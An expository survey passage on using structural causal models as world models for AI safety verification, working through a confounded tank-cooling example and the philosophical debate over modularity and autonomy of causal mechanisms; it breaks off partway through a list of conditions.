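# Causal models that stay valid when an agent acts: their use as world models in safety verification

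## Safety proofs, world models and interventions: the background

A causal model describes mathematically how each part of a system depends on the others, and therefore what happens when an outside intervention changes one part. Statisticians, economists and epidemiologists use such models to estimate the effect of a drug or a job-training scheme, often from data collected without an experiment. In the 1920s the geneticist Sewall Wright paired equations with diagrams whose arrows ran from causes to effects, and in the 1980s and 1990s James Robins, Judea Pearl and others developed a general mathematics of interventions.

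AI safety researchers have more recently found a use for these models. Some of them want to prove, not merely test, that an AI system will stay within acceptable limits. Such a proof is about a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts, so it applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. Accuracy is hard to achieve because the system's own actions can disrupt the regularities on which engineers based the model. Causal models look suited to the job because, unlike ordinary statistical models, they distinguish what an action causes from what tends to accompany it.

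### World model, safety specification, verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that current practice relies on testing, which can miss serious faults. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. They want AI developers to do what civil engineers did for bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

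Their proposal has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The strongest result is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for every input. If nobody can find one, the verifier may instead give a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing power grows.

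Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between inputs and outputs, for instance that a controller never emits a command above a certain size. But people mostly care about outcomes. The same valve command may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the plant does next, and only a model of the plant connects the command to its outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require a world model from which one can work out the consequences of any output.

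They also say the world model should include all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, and should over-approximate them conservatively where feasible. An over-approximate model permits everything that can happen and perhaps more, so if no behaviour in the model breaks the specification, none in the world does either. Human behaviour is harder to handle, and they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check the specification against each one.

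The demand allows coarse models, since the right level of detail depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. It is still a strong demand, because the effects in question are those of a system that has not yet run. The authors advise designers to assume that conditions will shift, because they think powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations. They also rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would give, and place expert-audited probabilistic causal models a little above the middle.

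### Predicting and acting

Engineers can write a world model by hand for simple, controlled settings. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that for a system that deals with human users, an economy or an ecosystem, much of the model will have to come from machine learning, which in practice means fitting it to past data. A model fitted this way may predict wrongly once an agent acts, and more data of the same kind does not fix this.

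A model fitted to records captures the associations that held while the records were collected. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the example of a seller who asks what will happen if the price doubles. The sales figures may include periods of high prices, but those prices had causes, such as a shortage or a tariff that also hit every competitor, and customers may choose differently when the price doubles without such a cause. Unless the seller can reproduce the earlier market conditions, the figures do not settle the question. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, applies the point to vehicles. A predictive model may capture the association between poor visibility and collisions, but the engineer who has to vouch for the vehicle must work out how the risk changes when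 visibility itself deteriorates.

Past data can also become outdated because other people respond to the system. Suppose an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them, which would undermine the inference that the car fails less than once in a million miles.

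Causal models directly address the seller's problem of separating a price's effect from the effects of whatever led to that price. They are less suited to cases where drivers change their habits, because the standard definition of an intervention assumes that the rest of the system keeps working as before.

### Structural causal models and interventions

An invented example defines the terms. A tank heats up under load, and its operators cool it. Let D be the load, A the cooling and T the temperature, each measured as a deviation from its usual level, so that a negative A means less cooling than usual. Suppose the tank works as follows.

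- D = N_D. The load comes from outside.
- A = D + N_A. The operators add one unit of cooling for each unit of extra load, give or take some scatter.
- T = 2D − A + N_T. A unit of load heats the tank by two degrees, and a unit of cooling lowers the temperature by one.

The noise terms N_D, N_A and N_T are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variances 1, 1/3 and 1.

These three lines form a structural causal model (SCM), which has one equation per variable, giving that variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. A mechanism is a single equation, or the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, asks readers to picture each equation as a physical process that takes the values on the right and assigns a value to the variable on the left. Each equation therefore describes causation in one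 direction only, from right to left. Rewriting the third line as A = 2D − T + N_T is valid algebra, but it would make temperature a cause of cooling, which it is not in the tank.

Leaving a variable out of an equation is also an assumption. The equation for D includes neither A nor T, so the model assumes that nothing the operators do changes the load. The noise terms stand for real background influences that the modeller has chosen not to explain. Regression residuals, by contrast, are by-products of the fitting and are uncorrelated with the predictors by construction.

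The graph of an SCM has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The tank's graph has the arrows D → A, D → T and A → T. Graphs of this kind usually contain no cycles. If the operators also reacted to the temperature, the modeller would have to split time into steps and give each step its own variables. When there are no cycles and the noise terms are independent, the joint distribution of all the variables breaks into a product with one factor per mechanism. For the tank this is

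P(d, a, t) = P(d) · P(a | d) · P(t | a, d).

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the mechanism of X by a value set from outside. Every other equation stays as it was, which is the assumption of modularity, and a disputed one. Under do(A = a) the tank's second line becomes A = a, the arrow from D to A disappears, and the lines for D and T remain. In the product, the factor for the changed variable drops out and the others stay:

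P(d, t | do(a)) = P(d) · P(t | a, d).

This is the truncated factorisation formula. In general, it multiplies the factors P(v | parents of v) for every variable v that has not been intervened on, with the intervened variables fixed at their new values. Robins published it in 1986 as the g-formula, and others later rediscovered it under other names (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, in *Causal Inference*).

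Programmers can perform the same surgery on a simulator. The planner in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) simulates each candidate action several steps ahead, discards every candidate whose predicted course breaks a safety condition, and defers if none remains. To treat actions as interventions, a short routine around the simulator predicts the next observation with no action, overwrites the variables that the action sets, and continues from there. The routine is exact in the paper's environments because actions there affect other variables only through the dynamics. The planner is a small working system similar to the three-part scheme, with a forward model, a safety condition and a rule for discarding candidates, but it checks only one predicted trajectory per candidate and yields no proof or bound.

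Most real controllers set a variable according to what they measure instead of holding it constant. A soft intervention models this by changing the variable's mechanism without fixing its value. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) describes such an intervention as replacing the variable's factor in the product and keeping the rest, with do(X = x) as the special case in which the new distribution puts all its weight on x. If an automatic controller takes over from the operators and reacts twice as strongly to load, so that A = 2D + N_A, then P(a | d) changes, while P(d) and P(t | a, d) stay the same.

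### What the tank's logs show and what cooling does

A confounder is a common cause of an action and its outcome, which makes their correlation differ from the action's effect. In the tank, the load D is a confounder because it leads the operators to add cooling and also heats the tank.

Suppose an analyst regresses T on A using the operators' logs. The slope is the covariance of A and T divided by the variance of A. The variance of A is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. The covariance of A with D is 1, so the covariance of A with T is 2 · 1 − 4/3 = 2/3. The slope is therefore (2/3) / (4/3) = +0.5. In the logs, each extra unit of cooling goes with a tank that is half a degree hotter on average.

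The effect of do(A = a) follows from the third equation. Cooling no longer depends on the load, so D keeps its mean of 0, and the mean of T is 2 · 0 − a = −a. Each unit of cooling lowers the temperature by one degree, so the analyst's slope has the wrong size and the wrong sign.

The gap arises because conditioning on a logged action weights P(t | a, d) by P(d | a), whereas intervening weights it by P(d). High cooling in the logs is evidence of high load, because operators turned the cooling up when the load rose, but a cooling level set from outside is not. Given A = a in the logs, the expected load is 0.75a, which adds 2 · 0.75a = 1.5a to the temperature and outweighs the −a from the cooling itself.

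| | In the logs, where A = a | After do(A = a) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of load D | 0.75a | 0 |
| Variance of D | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean of temperature T | 0.5a | −a |
| Variance of T | 2 | 5 |
| Mean of T when the load is also known to be d | 2d − a | 2d − a |
| Variance of T when the load is also known | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows show the remedy, which is to predict T from A and D together. A model that does this gives the same correct answer in the logs and after the intervention. Averaging its prediction, 2d − a, over the ordinary distribution of loads gives the overall effect of do(A = a), which is −a.

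A verifier that works from the wrong world model can produce a certificate that is valid but worthless. Suppose the safety specification is that the temperature T should not exceed 4, and a controller proposes to save power by holding the cooling at A = −2, a level well within the range in the logs. A correct calculation from the regression on A alone gives T a mean of −1 and a variance of 2, so the chance of exceeding 4 is about 1 in 5,000. An equally correct calculation from the SCM gives a mean of 2 and a variance of 5, so the chance is about 19 per cent.

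The same analyst would get a different slope from logs recorded under the automatic controller, where A = 2D + N_A. The covariance of A with T is then 4 − 13/3 = −1/3 and the variance of A is 13/3, so the slope is −1/13, or about −0.08. The tank is the same, but the slope of T on A depends on both the tank and its controller. Deploying an AI system replaces the controller and so changes the slope.

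Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove a general version of this for agents that work through several connected services, such as payment and shipping. They consider the best predictor that could be fitted to the observed transitions with unlimited data. When the agent itself sets an action, this predictor's expected squared error is at least the squared distance between its prediction and the true mean under intervention. For the tank that distance is 1.5a, so at A = −2 the regression's excess error is 9, on top of a variance of 5 that no predictor from A alone could remove. The theorem is the standard split of squared error into bias and variance, and it matters because the bias does not shrink as more logs are collected. They also show that the bias passes downstream, where further connections may amplify, dampen or cancel it.

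*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of an even starker case. A hidden variable U is 1 with probability p, and the action X and the outcome Y both copy it. Observing X = 1 makes it certain that Y = 1, but setting X = 1 leaves the probability that Y = 1 at p, because X has no effect on Y. The inequality between these probabilities was already known. The paper's advance is the machine-checked proof, which is of some interest to people who hope to build verifiers on such foundations.

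### Seeing, doing, imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, by the information that an answer requires.

The level of association, or seeing, concerns quantities such as P(t | a), which describes how hot the tank is likely to be given that the log shows a cooling of 1. Most machine learning deals with such questions, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places both supervised and unsupervised learning at this level. The level of intervention, or doing, concerns P(t | do(a)), which describes how hot the tank is likely to be if we set the cooling to 1. A learner that tries actions and receives rewards for them gathers information of this kind.

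The level of counterfactuals, or imagining, concerns what would have happened in a particular past case if something had been different. Suppose that yesterday the cooling was 1 and the temperature 3, and we want to know what the temperature would have been with a cooling of 2. The third equation implies that 2D + N_T was 4 yesterday, whatever the separate values of D and N_T, so the temperature would have been exactly 4 − 2 = 2. The interventional question with the same cooling concerns a new occasion, on which load and noise are unknown, so its answer is a distribution with mean −2 and variance 5.

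Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between interventional and counterfactual effects with a wager from a textbook. Somebody offers you 10,000 dollars for correctly guessing a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Guessing heads rather than tails has an interventional effect of zero, since the coin is fair, but a counterfactual effect of 10,000 dollars, given that you guessed heads and lost.

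Information at a lower level does not in general answer a question at a higher one. Suppose the tank's logs omit the load, and a rival modeller proposes an SCM with no confounder, in which A is pure noise with variance 4/3 and T = 0.5A plus independent noise with variance 2. This SCM implies the same joint distribution of A and T as the true model, but it implies that adding cooling heats the tank. No number of records of A and T alone can distinguish the two models, which is why Pearl insists that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. Even experiments leave many counterfactual questions open, because nobody can give a patient a drug and observe how the same patient would have fared without it.

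A safety proof needs at least the level of intervention because it must establish what will happen if the system acts. Some specifications also need the counterfactual level. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that contain counterfactual queries, and they cite definitions of harm that compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Identifying counterfactual quantities typically takes stronger assumptions than identifying interventional ones, and many of these assumptions are untestable.

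### When conditioning on an action equals intervening

The logs are enough to predict the effect of an action when nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. A short derivation in Pearl's 2009 overview shows why this condition suffices. Suppose that T depends on A and a noise term N through some function f, and that N is independent of A. Then the mean of T after do(A = a) is the mean of f(a, N). The mean of T among records with A = a is the mean of f(a, N) in those records. Because N is independent of A, selecting records by their value of A does not change the distribution of N, so the two means are equal.

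For the tank, write T = −A + (2D + N_T), where the bracket contains every influence on temperature other than cooling. In the logs the bracket correlates with A, so the derivation fails for a regression on A alone. Among records with the same load d, the bracket is 2d + N_T, which is independent of A, so the derivation works. The assumption therefore only has to hold given the variables the model conditions on, and statisticians call it the absence of unmeasured confounding. Those variables must not be effects of the action. In an example from Wang and colleagues, people with more education or stronger motivation are more likely to join a job-training programme and more likely to find work anyway. If the records contain education and motivation, and there are no other common causes, then comparing people with the same education and motivation gives the programme's effect.

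Operators could also break the link between load and cooling by setting the cooling at random. Then A = N_A, independent of D, and the slope of T on A in the resulting logs is −1, even if nobody recorded the load.

*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that learned world models meet the condition fairly often in fully instrumented simulators and on many table-top robots. In these settings the log records the actions and everything the controller used to choose them, so conditioning on an action is equivalent to intervening to set it. Models that learn from videos of people rarely meet the condition. The footage does not record the actions, so a second learned model has to infer them, and the people acted on information that the camera did not capture. The tank's logs would also lack information behind the operators' choices if the operators had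 watched a gauge that was not logged.

Some developers assume the condition holds. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), a video model learns the distribution of outcomes given a scene and an action. The paper assumes standard identifiability conditions so that the planner can treat this as the distribution under intervention. That is reasonable in a paper with a different focus, but developers making a safety case would have to justify the assumption for the particular logs they used.

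A second requirement, usually called positivity, is that the logs contain varied actions in each situation. In the tank, the scatter term N_A provides this variety. If N_A is zero, the operators follow the load exactly, so A = D in every record and T = D + N_T. The predictions T = D, T = A and T = 2D − A then fit the logs equally well, but they differ when a controller departs from the operators' habit. At a load of 1 and a cooling of −2 they give 1, −2 and 4, and only 4 is right. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes this failure in world models trained on data from a single behaviour policy. Where the policy's actions varied little, a model can fit the observed transitions while ignoring the action that the planner supplies, as T = D does.

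A world model can have low prediction error and still misrepresent how actions affect the system. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) attributes this to the training objective, which scores a model only on the action in each record and never compares that action with an alternative. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) provide evidence from a synthetic system of four objects and three irrelevant variables. The irrelevant variables correlated strongly with the action during training and in the opposite direction during the test. One model had to select the variable at which the action entered the system, and it selected an irrelevant variable in every test case. The model with the lowest error on both predictions and effects had no representation of where the action entered.

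To fix this, they saved the simulator's state, ran it once with the action and once with a reference action, and trained the model on the difference between the two futures. The selecting model found the right object in 99.95 per cent of cases when the immediate difference was used to label where the action entered and a training setting was slightly changed. The method requires restarting the world from exactly the same state, including the noise, but a real tank can be run only once from each state.

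## Autonomy and modularity: what stays the same when one mechanism is changed

The forecast for the tank after do(A = a) relied on modularity, the assumption that the equations for load and temperature stay the same when an intervention sets the cooling. Economists debated assumptions of this kind in the 1930s and 1940s, decades before Pearl's notation for interventions, because the statistical regularities they found kept breaking down.

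### Haavelmo's car

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo gave the classic account of autonomy. He imagines testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tester could measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle, and could use this relation to drive at any prescribed speed. But the relation doesn't explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo says that it has very little autonomy, because it holds only while a great many other relations hold. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have much more autonomy, because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others. Haavelmo credits the term "autonomy" to a 1938 memorandum by the economist Ragnar Frisch.

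Haavelmo defines autonomy using a class of structures, each a full system of equations. The class is wide enough that at least one structure approximately describes the economy in any practically conceivable situation. A relation such as a demand function holds in some of these structures and fails in the rest. Its degree of autonomy is higher when it holds in a larger part of the class. Haavelmo does not say how to measure the size of that part. Without a measure, the definition ranks two relations only when one holds in every structure where the other does, and also in some where the other fails.

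Low autonomy often comes from combining equations. In the tank, substituting the operators' rule A = D + N_A into T = 2D − A + N_T gives T = D − N_A + N_T. This equation correctly describes the logs, where each extra unit of load goes with a tank one degree hotter. When the automatic controller takes over, with A = 2D + N_A, the same substitution gives T = −N_A + N_T, so the load no longer affects the temperature, even though nothing inside the tank has changed. Haavelmo calls a relation derived from two or more others confluent. A confluent relation is usually less autonomous than the relations it is derived from, and never more.

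The table shows what happens to three relations under each of three changes: the load varies twice as widely as before, the controller replaces the operators, and a blockage in the pipes halves the effect of each unit of cooling.

| Relation | Wider load | New controller | Blockage |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2D − A + N_T | holds | holds | fails |
| T rises by 1 degree per unit of load | holds | fails (now 0) | fails (now 1.5) |
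| In the logs, T rises by 0.5 degrees per unit of cooling | fails (now 0.85) | fails (now −0.08) | fails (now 1) |

The first relation survives the most changes because it describes one mechanism, while the last survives none because it mixes all three. One speaker in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* made the same point about a new economic regime, where the value of a parameter may carry over from the past even though the expected value of one variable given another changes.

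Haavelmo doubted that statistics alone could pick out the autonomous relations, because the derived equations fit the old data as well as the originals do. Economists often found that they could predict well with fewer variables than their theory demanded, dropped the extra ones, and then saw the simplified relation fail on new data. The simplified relation had fit the old data because the variables had moved only in restricted ways. Finding the underlying relations required hypotheses about how the economy worked, and Haavelmo called this task an art.

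### Hurwicz, Pearl and Woodward

Haavelmo had already called autonomy a highly relative concept, since any system of relations might follow from a still more basic one. In 1962 the economist Leonid Hurwicz built this relativity into his definition of a structural model, under which a model is structural only with respect to a stated class of modifications. For example, T = D − N_A + N_T is a structural equation of the tank for someone who will only ever change the load, but not for someone who may replace the operators.

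Pearl's do(X = x) turned the idea of changing one mechanism while the others stay the same into a rule of calculation. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) treats autonomy and modularity as two names for much the same requirement behind that rule, but it helps to use "autonomy" for a single mechanism and "modularity" for a whole model.

Suppose each variable v in a model has a mechanism P(v | parents of v), and each intervention in a given class has a stated target.

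- A mechanism is autonomous with respect to the class if no intervention in the class that targets only other mechanisms changes it.
- A model is modular with respect to the class if all its mechanisms are autonomous with respect to it.

The analyst has to state in advance which mechanisms an intervention targets. If the analyst could decide afterwards that it had targeted every mechanism that changed, no model could fail the test of whether the other mechanisms stay the same. In Haavelmo's formal example, the remaining equations hold "by definition" because he describes the change as the replacement of one equation. Whether a real event, such as a new tax or a new controller, replaces only one equation is an empirical question.

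In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, the philosopher James Woodward argues that a causal relation has to survive some interventions but not all of them. The set of interventions and values over which it holds is its range of invariance. For example, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to its extension. This law predicts the force when someone sets the extension by hand, but it fails if the spring is overstretched. Woodward still counts the law as causal because it holds for smaller extensions.

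The relation between throttle and speed stops holding when something else in the car changes, whereas the spring's law stops holding when its own variable takes too extreme a value. The tank's temperature equation can fail in either way. It might hold under any change of controller and still give wrong answers when the cooling is so strong that the coolant freezes. A world model therefore needs to come with a statement of which other mechanisms may change and which values its own variables may take. An agent that tries unprecedented actions can violate either condition.

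### Three ideas close to modularity

According to *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, the causal Markov condition requires every variable to be independent of its non-descendants (the variables it does not affect), conditional on its parents (its direct causes). The condition concerns one distribution, recorded while nothing changes, whereas modularity compares distributions before and after a change. Either property can hold without the other.

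The rival modeller left the load out of the tank model and proposed T = 0.5A plus noise, with an arrow from A to T. This graph implies no independence, so the operators' logs satisfy the Markov condition. The model is still not modular, because replacing the operators' rule changes the slope of T on A from +0.5 to −1.

Suppose that the same load also heats a second tank, whose temperature is S = D + N_S, and that the records contain A and S but not D. Neither A nor S causes the other, so the Markov condition applied to these two alone would make them independent, but their covariance is 1 because both follow the load. An engineer can still fix the cooling of the first tank at any level without changing the second, so modularity holds even though the Markov condition fails. The condition is closely related to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that correlated quantities, in Papineau's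 words, "must be causally linked", as A and S are here through the unrecorded load.

Machine-learning researchers often invoke the principle of independent causal mechanisms, according to which the mechanisms of a system neither influence one another (modularity) nor carry information about one another. The second condition goes beyond modularity, and it implies that knowing how a cause is distributed does not help determine how the cause produces its effect. Some researchers use this condition to infer which of two correlated variables is the cause.

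An engineered system can satisfy modularity and still violate the further claim. The automatic controller multiplies the load by 2, the factor that exactly cancels the load's effect on the temperature. Anyone who knows this rule and its purpose can infer that a unit of load heats the tank twice as much as a unit of cooling cools it. The controller therefore carries information about the tank, even though an engineer can replace it without changing the tank. The same is true of any policy that a designer or a training process has fitted to its surroundings, so a safety argument about a trained agent should not rely on the further claim when modularity is enough.

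The last idea is constancy over time. Haavelmo separates it from autonomy because autonomy concerns hypothetical changes, whereas the observed persistence of a relation depends on which changes actually occur. The slope of 0.5 could hold for twenty years if the operators kept their habits and the load kept its pattern. Haavelmo also considers the case where the outside variables all follow regular paths over time. One variable in the system may then look like a function of another, and the function may fit every observation, but it gives no information about the effect of an arbitrary change in the second variable. An autonomous mechanism can also change gradually. If scale builds up in the pipes, the effect of cooling weakens each year, whoever runs the controls.

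The word "autonomous" can be confusing here, because mathematicians also use it for a dynamical system whose law of motion does not depend explicitly on time. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) examines how this notion relates to the modularity of SCMs.

### Hausman and Woodward's argument

Woodward and the philosopher Daniel Hausman argue from two premises that modularity, the ability to change mechanisms one at a time, follows from what a causal relation is.

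1. A correct and complete causal model has a separate equation for each separate mechanism.
2. Two mechanisms are separate only if it is possible, in principle, to change one and leave the other as it was.

It follows that in a correct and complete model each equation can, in principle, change on its own. This conclusion depends mainly on the claim about what makes mechanisms separate. If nothing could ever alter the operators' rule without also altering the physics of the tank, it would be hard to say why they were two mechanisms and not one. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, makes the same idea part of his account of mechanisms, which requires that the behaviour of each part can in principle change independently of the others.

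In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) use modularity to defend the Markov condition. They hold that the condition is implicit in the view that people can use causes to manipulate effects, so nobody can reject the condition and keep that view.

1. Hold fixed all the direct causes of X that appear in the model. Any variation that X still shows must come from causes that the model leaves out.
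2. Assume that no omitted cause acts on two of the model's variables. The leftover variation then works like a series of small interventions on X, because it can reach other variables only through X.
3. If X does not cause Y, interventions on X leave Y unchanged.
4. Therefore, once the direct causes of X are fixed, X is independent of every Y that it does not cause.

In the two-tank example, the first tank's cooling varies among records with the same load only because of the operators' scatter, N_A, which acts on nothing else. The cooling is therefore uncorrelated with the second tank's temperature in those records.

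The philosopher Nancy Cartwright attacked modularity, the Markov condition and the supposed link between them in a 2002 commentary, *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two*. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward conceded that her comments exposed gaps and rebuilt their central argument. They added in a companion paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), that violations of the Markov condition would be spontaneous correlations, which anyone who thinks of causes as means of manipulation expects not to find.

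The rebuilt argument did not settle the matter. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, calls the proof invalid. She also objects that its premise, that any relation which passes a certain kind of test is causal, is different from and less obvious than the idea that people can use causes to manipulate effects. The premise is the converse of the claim about interventions on X in the outline above. It states that if Y changes when somebody intervenes on X, then X causes Y. Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, agrees that the argument is invalid and finds its conclusion substantially weaker than the Markov condition. He traces the fault to Hausman and Woodward's formulation of modularity as a claim about pairs of variables and about interventions that cut a variable off from its usual causes. A reformulated version makes the argument valid,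 but he doubts that it adds much insight.

These criticisms weaken the argument from modularity to the Markov condition more than they weaken modularity itself. A verifier who computes the effect of an action by replacing one mechanism needs modularity to hold, whether or not it implies the Markov condition. For safety, the more pressing objections are therefore those that describe systems in which modularity fails.

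### Toasters, sealed bombs and carburettors

Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, distinguishes two meanings of the term. The first is that another set of laws is possible that differs only in the law for one effect. The second is that each effect has a cause all its own, which can bring it to any value in its range whatever the other causes are doing. The paper is mainly about the second.

Cartwright calls linear systems with such causes epistemically convenient. Each variable has its own outside term, and these terms can vary independently of one another. To find out whether one variable affects another, an experimenter can vary the first through its outside term, hold the other terms fixed and see whether the second changes. Cartwright proves that in these systems a causal hypothesis is correct exactly when it predicts the results of all such variations. She objects that her opponents assume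 all causal systems are like this.

One of her counterexamples is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it touches a trip plate, which completes a circuit. A solenoid then attracts a catch, which releases a lever that pushes the toast rack open. The lever clearly causes the rack to move, but the two are bolted together, and nothing in a working toaster moves the rack alone.

She also imagines a bomb whose mechanism works only in a vacuum, inside a casing that nobody can pierce without disturbing every step at once. If causation required, as part of its meaning, that each step could be changed separately, we would have to accept the unattractive conclusion that either nobody could build such a bomb or the steps inside the casing would not cause one another.

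The carburettor in Cartwright (2004), in *Causation*, an essay that she reprinted in her 2007 book *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, is her most useful example for engineers. Part of its operation follows a set of laws of roughly this form:

- gas in the chamber = f(airflow, pumped gas, gas leaving the emulsion tube; geometry)
- airflow = g(air pressure in the chamber; geometry)
- gas leaving the emulsion tube = h(gas in the tube, air pressure; geometry)
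- air pressure = j(suction of the pistons, throttle setting; geometry)

In Cartwright's carburettor example, each law contains parameters that depend on the shape of the chamber, so no law can change alone. Pearl illustrated modularity with a circuit in which each connection has its own physical basis. Cartwright replies that building a carburettor like that would waste space and material, and that good designers deliberately use one feature for several purposes. Someone might widen the venturi, the passage through which the pistons suck in air, to let more gas through and get more acceleration from each press of the pedal. This will probably be counterproductive, because it also alters the pressure drop that draws the gas out of its nozzle.

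Hausman replies to such cases that the complete cause of anything includes helping factors and the absence of disturbances. Two effects are therefore unlikely to share every part of their causes, even if they share the part that people usually mention. In the toaster, the bolts that hold the rack to the lever could count as a cause that belongs to the rack alone. Cartwright answers that the bolts are among the facts that make this the toaster it is, so they explain why the causal laws hold and are not themselves causes within those laws. She also asks where their probabilities would come from if they did count as causes. The bolts are always in place in toasters built to the design, and although they may vary in toasters from a real factory, the faults need not be independent. Disturbances often destroy the relation between cause and effect instead of adding a little to the effect.

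Pearl also defends modularity by arguing that counterfactual statements would be ambiguous without it. Cartwright agrees that his method gives each counterfactual a definite meaning, but says other methods would too. Suppose a single cause completely determines two effects, and someone asks what the second effect would have been if the first had been different. One could answer by changing the common cause, which would change the second effect as well. This answer is reasonable for some purposes, though it does not mean that one effect causes the other.

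Another possible reply is to add the geometry to the carburettor's model as a variable. Widening the venturi is then an intervention on that variable. All four laws take geometry as an input, so none of them changes, and the enlarged model is modular with respect to redesigns. Cartwright could object, as she does about the bolts, that geometry belongs to the description of the machine and not among its causes. A modeller can make correct predictions without settling that question, but does need to know that someone may alter the geometry. If the model omits it, a verifier would naturally change one law and wrongly keep the other three.

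### A matter of meaning or a matter of fact

This debate produced two readings of modularity. Hausman and Woodward hold that modularity is part of what causation means, and Cartwright attributes a similar view to Pearl and the economist Stephen LeRoy. On this reading, equations that cannot be changed separately, even in principle, do not describe separate causal mechanisms. If modularity fails, the modeller has chosen the wrong equations and should look for a better set. According to Cartwright, Woodward also accepts the converse, that a relation which correctly predicts the results of suitable interventions is thereby causal.

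Cartwright regards modularity as an empirical fact about some systems. Pearl's circuit is modular and the carburettor is not, although both are causal systems. She thinks the notion is worth keeping, because in a modular system the question of what would happen if someone intervened on one variable has a definite answer. She wants people to check that their own system is modular before they rely on that answer.

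The carburettor example is more directly relevant to safety than the sealed bomb. The defence that separate changes are possible "in principle" works for the bomb, since a sufficiently ingenious intervener might get past the casing. It is little help to an engineer whose agent will act through the pedal, the valve or the shape of the chamber, because the engineer needs to know the effects of those actual interventions. In practice, the engineer has the same work to do whether modularity is part of the meaning of causation or an empirical fact. In the first case the engineer must show that the equations are the causal ones, and in the second that the system is modular.

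Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, take a less strict view. They see a causal model as a tool for a limited agent, which treats the world as if it had certain causal properties because doing so helps, and they favour "good enough" models over mathematical guarantees of identifiability. This is reasonable advice for building an agent that has to cope with unfamiliar situations, but it does not help much with a safety proof, which is meant to rule out the cases in which a usually helpful model goes wrong.

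### Naming the class of interventions

On both readings, a relation is invariant only with respect to a specified class of interventions. T = 2D − A + N_T is invariant under changes of controller but not under blockages. The carburettor's laws are invariant under movements of the pedal but not under changes in geometry. Hurwicz's classes of modifications, Woodward's ranges and Haavelmo's classes of structures all serve to specify such a class, as does the condition that Peters and colleagues attach to their result. They show that, in linear SCMs without cycles, the distribution of a target variable given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variable except the target.

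A world model's stated assumptions should include the class of changes under which its other mechanisms stay the same. In the tank example, the calculation that gave a 19 per cent chance of exceeding 4 degrees when the cooling stays at −2 should state that the temperature equation and the distribution of loads are the same under any rule for setting the cooling, as long as the cooling stays between −3 and 3 and the pipes are clear. These limits are invented, but a real safety case would have to supply and defend such figures. A reviewer can then ask whether the agent could do something outside the class, such as shifting load from one tank to another or running the pump hard enough to damage the pipes. Without the stated assumption, the reviewer cannot tell whether the proof covers these possibilities.

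Neither the data nor the do-notation determines which mechanisms stay fixed under an intervention. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) argues that choosing which concrete manipulation to represent as do(X = x), and which relations to hold fixed while it happens, is a conjecture that goes beyond the observations. An error in this conjecture is especially troublesome for a verifier because the proof does not check it. Every step of the proof can be correct while the agent's actual behaviour changes a mechanism that the model holds fixed.

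## When an agent's act is not the intervention in the model

An agent acts by sending a signal to a valve or a message to a supplier, whereas do(X = x) changes an equation in the model. A verifier who uses the changed equation to predict the effects of the agent's act has to show that the act corresponds to that change. The two may not correspond even when every equation in the model is correct.

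### From a command to do(X = x)

Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, define an intervention by adding a switch I to the model. While I is off, the variables follow the distribution in the logs. The switch has no causes of its own and directly causes only its target X. Turning it on replaces only the mechanism of X. A hard intervention, such as do(X = x), removes the influence of X's usual causes, while a soft one does not.

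In a study of how income affects health, assigning people incomes at random would be a hard intervention, but it would be expensive and unethical. Paying everybody an extra 10,000 dollars a year is a soft intervention, because income still depends on education and family background. The philosopher John Campbell argues that nobody can perform a hard intervention on a mental state, because a belief that someone is made to hold still depends on what they believed before. By the same argument, an agent that works by persuading people performs soft interventions at best.

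Suppose a controller commands the tank's cooling to stay at −2, as in the proposal to save power. The command counts as do(A = −2) if five conditions hold.

1. The command takes effect. The cooling really is −2 whatever the load, and no safety relay overrides the signal.
2. Nothing that affects the temperature by another route influences the choice of command.
3. The command changes the mechanism for cooling and no other mechanism.
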